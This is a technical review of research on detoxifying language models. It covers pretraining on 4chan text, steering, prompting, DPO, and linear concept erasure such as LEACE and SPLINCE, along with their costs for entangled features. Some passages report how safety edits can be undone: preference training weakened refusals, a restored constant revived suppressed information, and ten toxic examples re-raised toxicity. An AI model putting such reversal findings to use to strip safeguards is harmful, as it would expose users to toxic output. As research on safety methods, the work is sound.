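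Li and colleagues chose the 10 percent model for the detailed comparison because it did best on ToxiGen, so its ToxiGen scores probably benefit from some luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap at the weak setting, but it makes the exact best share of toxic text uncertain. Li and colleagues say that 10 percent suits their small models and corpora, and that developers should find the best share by experiment.

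### Prompting, fine-tuning and preference training

Prompting, like steering, worked better when the training data included 4chan text. Li and colleagues tried a prompt that began "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". In the clean model, it lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 32.12 but left the RealToxicityPrompts score almost unchanged, at 31.00. In the 10 percent model, the scores fell to 29.07 on ToxiGen and 24.84 on RealToxicityPrompts. With the prompt, the 10 percent model was less toxic than the clean model on both tests and had the same loss, 2.62.

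The prompt may work better on models that have seen more toxic text because a model has to connect the words "toxic content" with a kind of text to avoid, and the clean model has seen few examples of such text. This explanation is simpler than one based on less overlap, because a prompt doesn't push activations along a fixed direction and it's unclear how less overlap would make it more effective.

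Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two methods that label training text as toxic or harmless and then prompt the model with the harmless label. INST, the better of the two on ToxiGen, scored 18.99 there but 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73. The 10 percent model with weak steering did better on all three measures.

Finally, they applied two standard forms of post-training. They did supervised fine-tuning on example responses to general instructions and questions about code and other subjects, and direct preference optimization (DPO) on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferred and rejected responses.

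| 4chan share | ToxiGen, fine-tuning | ToxiGen, DPO | RealToxicityPrompts, fine-tuning | RealToxicityPrompts, DPO | Loss, fine-tuning | Loss, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 | 28.00 | 29.67 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 | 26.21 | 19.85 | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 | 25.78 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 | 25.81 | 13.19 | 2.73 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 | 26.39 | 15.97 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

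After fine-tuning, the lowest ToxiGen score among the 4chan models was only 1.8 points below the clean model's. Fine-tuning lowered the 10 percent model's score by 11.9 points and the clean model's by 2.1, but most of the larger drop came from removing toxicity that the forum text had added. The instruction data seems to have replaced the forum style with that of a helpful assistant, leaving all the models with similar scores.

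After DPO, the best ToxiGen score was 12 points below the clean model's. The losses differed by at most 0.05, so greater damage to the model is unlikely to explain the gap. On both tests, the best models had 10 or 15 percent 4chan text in their training data, and the differences between them were too small to matter.

After DPO, the model trained with 10 percent 4chan text had a larger advantage over the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts (16.7 points) than on ToxiGen (11.4 points), the reverse of the pattern with steering. It scored 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.73, while the steered models reached about 14 only at a loss of 2.85 or more. Training with 4chan text can therefore allow much better detoxification on RealToxicityPrompts too, and the steering directions are the more likely reason that steering didn't achieve it.

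Li and colleagues suggest that their findings could extend beyond linear steering. The DPO results extend the practical finding but provide little support for the geometric explanation. DPO changes the model's parameters and isn't confined to one direction, so it can work around an overlap that would cause side effects under steering.

An experiment on refusals shows a similar pattern. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of an early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint, each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. They then gave every copy the same fine-tuning and DPO, with UltraFeedback again used for the DPO. One source was safety text that combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers with critiques of them.

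After fine-tuning, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. DPO then lowered the rate at which they refused harmful requests, by 32.2 points in the copy trained on web text but only 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. Training on mathematical or educational text did little or nothing to reduce this drop.

So pretraining data can determine how a model responds to DPO even when fine-tuned models look alike, which makes the 4chan result more credible. But the same preference data, UltraFeedback, weakened refusals in this experiment, so it doesn't reliably make models safer. The safety text protected refusals only when it came last in pretraining, and the effect almost disappeared when the added text amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training data. If the same holds for toxicity, the share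 of toxic text may matter more than the total amount, and a small quantity in a very large corpus would do little to help DPO.

### Explanations that need no change in overlap

The large gain on ToxiGen at equal loss still needs an explanation. Lower entanglement would produce it, but so would several other changes.

Better choice of heads may explain part of the gap between the two models. Inference-time intervention selects heads by probe accuracy, and noise affects the selection less when a few heads are clearly superior. If many of the 30 heads selected in the clean model had little influence on toxic output, shifting them would raise the loss without much benefit. But high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee influence. Billa's probes, for example, were accurate even in early layers where steering had no effect. Choosing heads by their measured effect on toxicity in both models would show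 how much of the gap comes from selection.

The steering direction could also be more accurate. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data, better separation was associated with more accurate recovery of a feature's true direction. If the steering vector is at an angle φ to the true toxicity direction, a shift that lowers toxicity by one unit also moves the activation by tan φ at right angles to the true direction. If the damage comes from this extra movement and grows with its square, reducing the error from 60 to 30 degrees gives the same change in toxicity with a ninth of the damage. That is close to the reduction on ToxiGen, and it requires no change in the angle between any two features.

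Random sampling would not cause errors that large here. If noise is similar in every direction, then with about 7,000 sentences and 64 or 128 dimensions per head, sampling would shift the mean difference by only 8 to 11 degrees in a head that is 75 percent accurate. A larger error would have to come from incidental differences between the toxic and harmless sentences, such as topic or length. These could dominate the mean difference in a clean model that barely distinguishes implicit hate from harmless statements, and matter less in a model where toxicity itself makes a large difference.

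A third possibility is that the 4chan model's toxicity direction has more influence on what it writes. That model has learned to produce abuse as well as recognise it, so a small change along the direction may alter many words of its output, while the same change in the clean model might alter few. Separability and steerability can develop at different times. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li et al., 2025) found that a model could express anger well before linear steering could reliably induce it. Steering both 4chan and clean models towards toxicity would help test this possibility. If the 4chan model became much more abusive than the clean model for the same added loss, the direction's greater influence on output would be a plausible reason.

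Exposure to toxic text can also improve control when nobody edits the activations. Sam and colleagues inserted markers into harmful training text and used a search method that keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. The method worked best in models that had seen marked text from the start of pretraining. It relies on the model's ability to recognise harmful text and involves no steering, so overlapping directions can't cause steering damage. The markers make this an easier case than raw 4chan text, but better recognition could also explain why prompting worked better in the 10 percent model.

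The gain on ToxiGen could even come from more overlap. Every ToxiGen prompt concerns a minority group, and toxicity classifiers often flag harmless mentions of such groups. If training on 4chan text led the model to associate minorities with abuse, steering it away from toxicity might also steer it away from talking about minorities. Its ToxiGen score would then drop sharply, while the benefit on RealToxicityPrompts, which isn't built around these groups, would be smaller. The loss on ordinary web text would hardly change, since little of that text is about minorities.

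This would produce the pattern Li and colleagues found with steering, but no one has tested whether it is the cause. One test would be to count how often the steered models still mention a minority group when they continue harmless ToxiGen prompts about it. If the 10 percent model omits the group much more often than the clean one, part of its apparent reduction in toxicity comes from not mentioning minorities.

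## Concept erasure and the cost of shared directions

Li and colleagues' steering results are hard to interpret partly because the same strength setting may push one model further than another. Linear concept erasure has no strength setting. It changes activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can recover the concept from them. How much it harms the model's handling of ordinary text therefore depends more directly on what else the model stores along the same direction.

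### Linear guardedness

Activations linearly guard a label if no linear classifier predicts the label from them better than a constant guess does. For example, if 30 percent of sentences are toxic and their activations linearly guard toxicity, no linear classifier can do better than giving every sentence a 30 percent chance of being toxic.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant score exactly when every class has the same average activation. Suppose toxic and harmless sentences have the same mean activation. A linear probe's average score for each group is its score at the group's mean, so both groups get the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, variation around that average can only raise a convex loss such as cross-entropy, so giving every sentence the average score would do at least as well. If the means differ,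 a probe with a small weight along the difference has lower cross-entropy than the best constant score.

The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe fitted to those same examples will fail by construction, so testing the eraser requires new examples. The guarantee also doesn't cover non-linear classifiers, which can use differences between groups that have the same mean.

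### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits would make the two means equal, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ and whiten the activations. Whitening rescales and mixes the coordinates so that the variance is 1 in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
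2. Find the direction that covaries with the label, and set every activation's component along it to zero.
3. Reverse the whitening and add μ back.

For a yes-or-no label such as toxicity, there is only one direction to remove in step 2, and the whole procedure reduces to

*x*′ = *x* − *δ* · (*p* · (*x* − μ)) / (*p* · *δ*),

where *δ* = μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference between the toxic and harmless means, and *p* = Σ⁻¹*δ* points along the best linear probe when both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. LEACE thus uses the probe to measure how toxic an activation looks, then subtracts that amount along the difference between the means.

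A simpler method, orthogonal projection, deletes everything along *δ*. If the toxicity and slang directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the slang vector keeps 60 percent of its length. LEACE can preserve more of the slang vector because the best probe partly ignores features that vary a lot without helping to predict the label. In the earlier model with two features and random noise, the slang vector keeps 86 percent of its length under LEACE if slang has three times the standard deviation of the noise, but only 64 percent if the standard deviations are equal.

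The damage therefore depends on the text researchers use to fit the eraser, as well as on the model. ToxiGen's machine-generated sentences probably contain little slang, so fitting an eraser to them does little to preserve information about slang. Online comments would be a better choice because their slang varies widely.

### The price of an overlap

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) calculate how much a linear edit must weaken a neighbouring feature. Let *v* and *u* be the unit vectors for toxicity and the neighbouring feature, with cosine similarity ρ. Deleting everything along *v* turns *u* into *u* − ρ*v*, which has length √(1 − ρ²).

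An edit *P* that removes toxicity and leaves the neighbour intact must satisfy *Pv* = 0 and *Pu* = *u*. It therefore maps *u* − ρ*v*, which has length √(1 − ρ²), to *u*, which has length 1. So the edit must amplify some activations by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), and it amplifies any noise in the direction of *u* − ρ*v* by the same factor.

| Overlap ρ | Neighbour's length after deleting *v* | Amplification needed to keep it intact |
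|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |

For the twelve features in Li and colleagues' toy transformer, the lowest overlap the Welch bound allows is about 0.43, and the well-sampled features reached roughly 0.8. In a language model with activations of 1,024 numbers, two tokens' output vectors typically have an overlap of 0.03, and at that overlap erasing one direction removes almost nothing from the neighbouring feature. This geometric side effect matters only if toxicity has at least one neighbour much closer than usual.

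Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which two features, A and B, have exactly opposite directions. They used small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions. Each feature was present in 10 percent of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. After they erased B with LEACE in 30 trained networks, a linear probe could no longer detect B, but A's mean squared error rose from 0.020 to 0.044. This was slightly less accurate than always guessing that A was absent, which would give an error of about 0.041.

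The average error over all 15 remaining features also rose, from 0.0228 to 0.0270. Feature A accounts for less than 40 percent of this increase, and the other 14 features for the rest. Li and colleagues' definition of entanglement counts only the closest neighbour, but deleting one of four dimensions harms every feature that used it. In a model whose activations have 1,024 numbers, one deleted direction is a far smaller share of the space. In an attention head with 64, it is about 1.6 percent, so erasing toxicity head by head could do more damage than erasing it from the residual stream.

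The researchers imposed the opposite directions. When 240 networks learned their own directions instead, only 13 placed A and B nearly opposite each other. The number rose to 116 out of 240 when A and B occurred together as rarely as the experiment allowed, although this change also made the features less common. The result fits the earlier argument that a model with limited space would pair toxicity with an unrelated subject that seldom appears in the same text. Erasing toxicity could then harm the model's handling of that subject, and the harm could be missed if nobody tested for it.

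Suppressing only the output avoids this side effect. When Samanta and colleagues trained the network to stop reporting B without changing the activations, A's error stayed at 0.020. But the activations still contained information about B, and in 100 such networks, restoring a single saved constant raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. Preference training seems to leave language models open to a similar reversal, since Lee and colleagues found that it hardly changed GPT-2's toxic value vectors.

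### What more exposure should change

Under the superposition argument, if training on more toxic text moves the toxicity direction away from those of other features, erasing toxicity should do less harm to the model's handling of benign text. If the largest overlap fell from 0.8 to 0.43, the closest neighbouring direction would keep 0.90 of its length after orthogonal projection, instead of 0.60.

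Researchers could also use erasure to distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that toxic and harmless activations move further apart without any direction rotating. This would also improve probe accuracy. But if the spread within each group stays the same, a wider gap doesn't change the matrix that LEACE applies, which depends only on the directions of *δ* and *p*. The only other effect of the gap is to shift harmless sentences by a constant amount towards the overall mean. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the constant so that the harmless mean stays where it was, which doesn't affect the guarantee. If erasure then did less harm, better separation alone wouldn't be the reason.

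The argument also suggests that with more exposure to toxicity, less information about it should remain for a non-linear classifier to detect after erasure. Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the most frequent words in their autoencoders, while many rarer words needed a non-linear one. If more exposure likewise makes toxicity recoverable by a linear decoder, a linear eraser should remove more of it.

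This second prediction is much less secure. If a model adds *v* to the activation of every toxic sentence, and toxicity is independent of all other features, then an edit with *Pv* = 0 removes all information about toxicity, whatever the overlap. Some information remains when "toxic" covers several kinds of sentence. Suppose a model places harmless sentences at (0, 0), insults at (2, 0) and implicit hate at (0, 2), with equal numbers of insults and implicit hate. The mean difference is (1, 1). LEACE removes that direction and leaves insults and implicit hate on opposite sides of the harmless sentences, equally far away. The toxic and harmless means are now equal, but a classifier that uses distance from the harmless mean labels every sentence correctly.

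More exposure could make this better or worse. A model might learn what insults and implicit hate have in common and encode both along one direction, which LEACE would remove. Or it might learn to recognise coded slurs and particular stereotypes, each with its own direction, in which case removing one direction would leave more behind.

A later layer can also make the remaining information about the concept linearly separable again. In the example, a layer that computed the distance from the middle would recreate a gap between the two means. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to each layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. This removes another direction at each layer, so any loss of other information that shares those directions can accumulate.

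Erasing more than the differences between class means can make the classes easier to learn. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) trained image classifiers on images from which they had erased information about the class. LEACE slowed learning on every dataset and architecture they tried, but did not stop it. They also developed a method that gives all classes the same covariance as well as the same mean. Because it edits each class differently, the edits themselves can reveal the class. Some advanced networks learned to use these edits after about 16 passes through the data and ended with a lower loss than on the original images.

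### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published study that erases toxicity from models differing only in their exposure to toxic text, so both predictions are untested. Li and colleagues' twelve models would be enough for a first test:

1. Fit LEACE to the residual stream at every layer in turn. Use a large set of human-written comments in which toxic and harmless examples are equally common and mention minority groups equally often.
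2. Confirm on new sentences that a linear probe has an AUC near 0.5.
3. Measure the rise in cross-entropy loss on harmless text, separately for slang, angry complaints, news about minorities and a wide range of unrelated subjects.
4. Train a small neural network to detect toxicity in the erased activations, and record its AUC.
5. Repeat step 3 after deleting one random whitened direction per layer instead of the one for toxicity.

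The size of the comment set matters because a clean model separates the groups less well, which makes the difference between their means harder to estimate. With 1,024 dimensions and 7,000 sentences, sampling error alone could turn the estimated direction by about 30 degrees in a model where a probe is 75 percent accurate. Assuming similar noise in every direction, the error would be only about 4 degrees with the half million Jigsaw comments Lee and colleagues used, even if balancing the examples removed 10 percent of them.

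The random deletions in step 5 measure how well each model tolerates losing any direction, since a model trained on more text might be more robust in general. If the superposition argument is right, the loss from erasing toxicity will fall as the share of 4chan text rises, while the loss from random deletions will stay about the same. If both fall together, the cause is probably general robustness.

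Testing erasure separately on different kinds of harmless text would show whether the damage falls for unrelated subjects, as a shortage of space implies, or only for slang and angry complaints. If the damage stayed constant while probe accuracy improved, we could not infer low entanglement from separability, even in the models that inspired that inference.

### Erasing toxicity from existing models

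Researchers have removed toxicity from models with unknown or uncontrolled exposure, using methods other than LEACE. The table gives results on RealToxicityPrompts, with toxicity scored from 0 to 1. The last column converts each rise in perplexity to a rise in cross-entropy loss. Because the studies used different toxicity classifiers and generated different amounts of text, small differences between rows mean little.

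| Method | Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global subspace projection | Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.253 | 0.07 |
| Global subspace projection | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.245 | 0.14 |
| Global subspace projection | Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.228 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-based subspace | Mistral-7B | 0.504 | 0.314 | 0.18 |
| Gradient-based subspace | GPT-J 6B | 0.509 | 0.362 | 0.14 |
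| Gradient-based subspace | GPT-2 Medium | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.01 |
| Representation-erasure training | GPT-2 small | 0.512 | 0.191 | 0.01 |

Duan and colleagues, who had concluded that toxicity occupies several directions, introduced global subspace projection. This method edits the parameters of the feed-forward blocks so that the blocks can no longer write to the toxic subspace. The attention heads can still write to it, so the erasure is incomplete.

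Their control experiment suggests that ordinary text depends on the toxic directions less than on most others. In Qwen3-8B, blocking a random subspace of the same size raised the loss by 0.27, nearly four times as much as blocking the toxic one, and didn't reduce toxicity. Blocking the random subspace also raised the loss more in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-14B, though only slightly more in Gemma. Average loss could still miss serious harm to similar but non-toxic text, such as angry letters and friendly swearing, because such text makes up only a small part of most test sets.

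The gradient-based method in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* starts from toxic text that the model has written. For each toxic word, it computes the gradient, which is the direction of change to the final activation that would most increase that word's probability. For a linear output layer, this is the word's output vector minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The method then finds the main directions among these gradients and removes part of every activation's component along them.

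The subspace therefore mostly encodes offensive vocabulary. Given a sentence ending "to know he's full of", the unedited Mistral-7B produced a swear word. The edited model wrote "it" and continued, which removes the obscenity but leaves much of the contempt. Removing half of the component gave the best compromise in Mistral-7B, because perplexity rose sharply when more than about 70 percent was removed. The model evidently also uses these directions to predict ordinary text.

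The paper attributes the failure on GPT-2 Medium to the model's small size. That explanation is doubtful because DETOX, another projection method in the same comparison, lowered the model's toxicity from 0.543 to 0.245, with an added loss of 0.11. The choice of directions is a more likely cause.

A more promising variant applied the edit to Mistral-7B only when a classifier predicted toxic output. Toxicity fell to 0.286, lower than with the constant edit, and the added loss fell from 0.18 to 0.11. Accurate detection can thus reduce the added loss from erasing a shared direction even when the features remain entangled, because most harmless text is not edited. If toxic training data improves detection, it could therefore reduce the added loss even if entanglement stayed the same.

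Of the three methods, representation-erasure training does the least damage to the model's other abilities. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues train a small classifier to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones by their final-layer activations. They simultaneously train the language model to make the classifier fail, while keeping the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original. Because this training changes the model's parameters, it can rearrange features that a fixed projection would have to damage together.

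In GPT-2 small, toxicity fell to 0.191 with a two-layer discriminator and to 0.240 with a linear one, at almost the same perplexity. This suggests that some of the information behind toxic output isn't linearly readable. Even with two layers, some of that information may remain. Fine-tuning a treated GPT-2 Medium on just ten toxic examples raised its toxicity from 0.206 to 0.294. The increase was larger after preference training, from 0.224 to 0.357.

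Samanta and colleagues found a mechanism that may help this kind of training. When they unfroze the part of their network that forms the activations, training only the other outputs weakened B, even though B's output no longer affected the loss. B had been interfering with the features the network still had to output, so shrinking B improved them. For a developer who can retrain a model, overlap may therefore be less of an obstacle than the projection formula implies.

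In *From Directions to Cones*, deleting a candidate toxicity direction made the output unintelligible, probably because the direction was badly chosen. The researchers took it from the difference between a model that produced toxic text and one that didn't, which can include anything else that sets the two models apart. Deleting directions for truth barely changed the models' answers to ordinary instructions, but the researchers had trained those directions to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

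Measuring perplexity on existing text can also fail to reveal that a model avoids the subject of a prompt. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) measured how closely each continuation matched its prompt. Their method learns a non-linear encoding that contains as little information about toxicity as possible, then reconstructs the activation as if the text were harmless. In Qwen2.5-7B, a moderate setting lowered toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074 and similarity to the prompt from 0.387 to 0.352. The strongest setting lowered toxicity to 0.018, but similarity fell to 0.263 and the perplexity of the generated text doubled. Part of this further reduction in toxicity may therefore come from changing the subject.

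### When toxicity and group mentions occur together

Erasure can damage a feature even if its direction is perpendicular to the toxicity direction. Suppose 60 percent of the toxic sentences used to fit the eraser mention a minority group, but only 20 percent of the harmless ones do. Suppose also that the model adds a unit vector *t* to toxic sentences and a perpendicular unit vector *g* to sentences that mention a group. The difference between the toxic and harmless means is then *t* + 0.4*g*, and LEACE has to remove it.

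The next table gives the reading along *g* before and after erasure, assuming that toxic and harmless sentences are equally common and there is little noise.

| Sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no group | 0 | 0.2 |
| Harmless, mentions a group | 1 | 1.2 |
| Toxic, no group | 0 | −0.2 |
| Toxic, mentions a group | 1 | 0.8 |

The toxic and harmless sentences now both have an average reading of 0.4, so the erasure has succeeded by its own definition. But it has also altered the signal for group mentions, and toxicity is still detectable among sentences about groups, where the toxic ones have readings of 0.8 and the harmless ones 1.2.

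He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose that after erasure, toxic and harmless activations have the same mean *m*₁ among sentences that mention a group, and the same mean *m*₀ among those that don't. In the example, the average toxic activation would be 0.6*m*₁ + 0.4*m*₀ and the average harmless one 0.2*m*₁ + 0.8*m*₀. The difference is 0.4(*m*₁ − *m*₀), which is zero only if *m*₁ and *m*₀ are equal. In that case, no linear classifier can detect group mentions any more. An eraser can therefore hide toxicity overall or within each kind of sentence, but doing both removes the linear signal for group mentions.

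The conflict comes from the proportions of 60 and 20 percent in the sentences, so it doesn't depend on how much toxic text the model has seen or how far apart its feature directions are. He and his colleagues observed the problem in images, where they could vary the strength of the correlation. They tried to erase one attribute from photographs of celebrities while preserving another, using 85 pairs of attributes and four models. In all four models, the erased attribute was still detectable after LEACE among photographs that shared the other attribute.

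Their remedy is a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each kind of sentence, or in their case each kind of image. They tested it on a linear classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, erasing the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. Ordinary LEACE made the classifier less accurate, and the new version recovered most of the lost accuracy. For toxicity, the equivalent would be to remove only *t*. Someone who knew that a sentence mentioned a group could still guess that it was more likely to be toxic, but only because sentences that mention groups are more often toxic in the data.

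Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLINCE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It removes the same direction as LEACE but also requires the activations to keep their original covariance with a label the user wants to preserve. They tested it on gender in Llama models, trying to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. Before either method was applied, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0 in Llama 3 8B. The factor was 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE. Both methods removed the influence of stereotypes almost completely.

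In their only experiment with toxicity, they erased the language of a comment (English, German or French) from a text-embedding model and tried to preserve information about whether the comment was toxic, which detoxification would try to remove. The more strongly toxicity and language were correlated in the training data, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE on test data without the correlation.

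SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE comes from keeping the signal where the model's existing layers use it, not from recovering lost information. Holstege and colleagues prove that if researchers refit an unregularised linear classifier after the edit, its predictions are the same with either method. The advantage matters for a language model because its later layers usually stay fixed, but SPLINCE sometimes failed when the team applied it to middle layers.

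A detoxifier can avoid much of the problem by fitting the eraser to data in which group mentions are equally common in toxic and harmless text, as they are in ToxiGen. The mean difference in the example would then be *t* alone. But balanced data can't correct an association the model itself has learned. If training on 4chan posts has turned the directions for minority groups towards toxicity, the overlap is in the activations, and removing *t* will shorten those directions too. Training on these posts could then make erasure less damaging to text about recipes and chess but more damaging to text about minorities.
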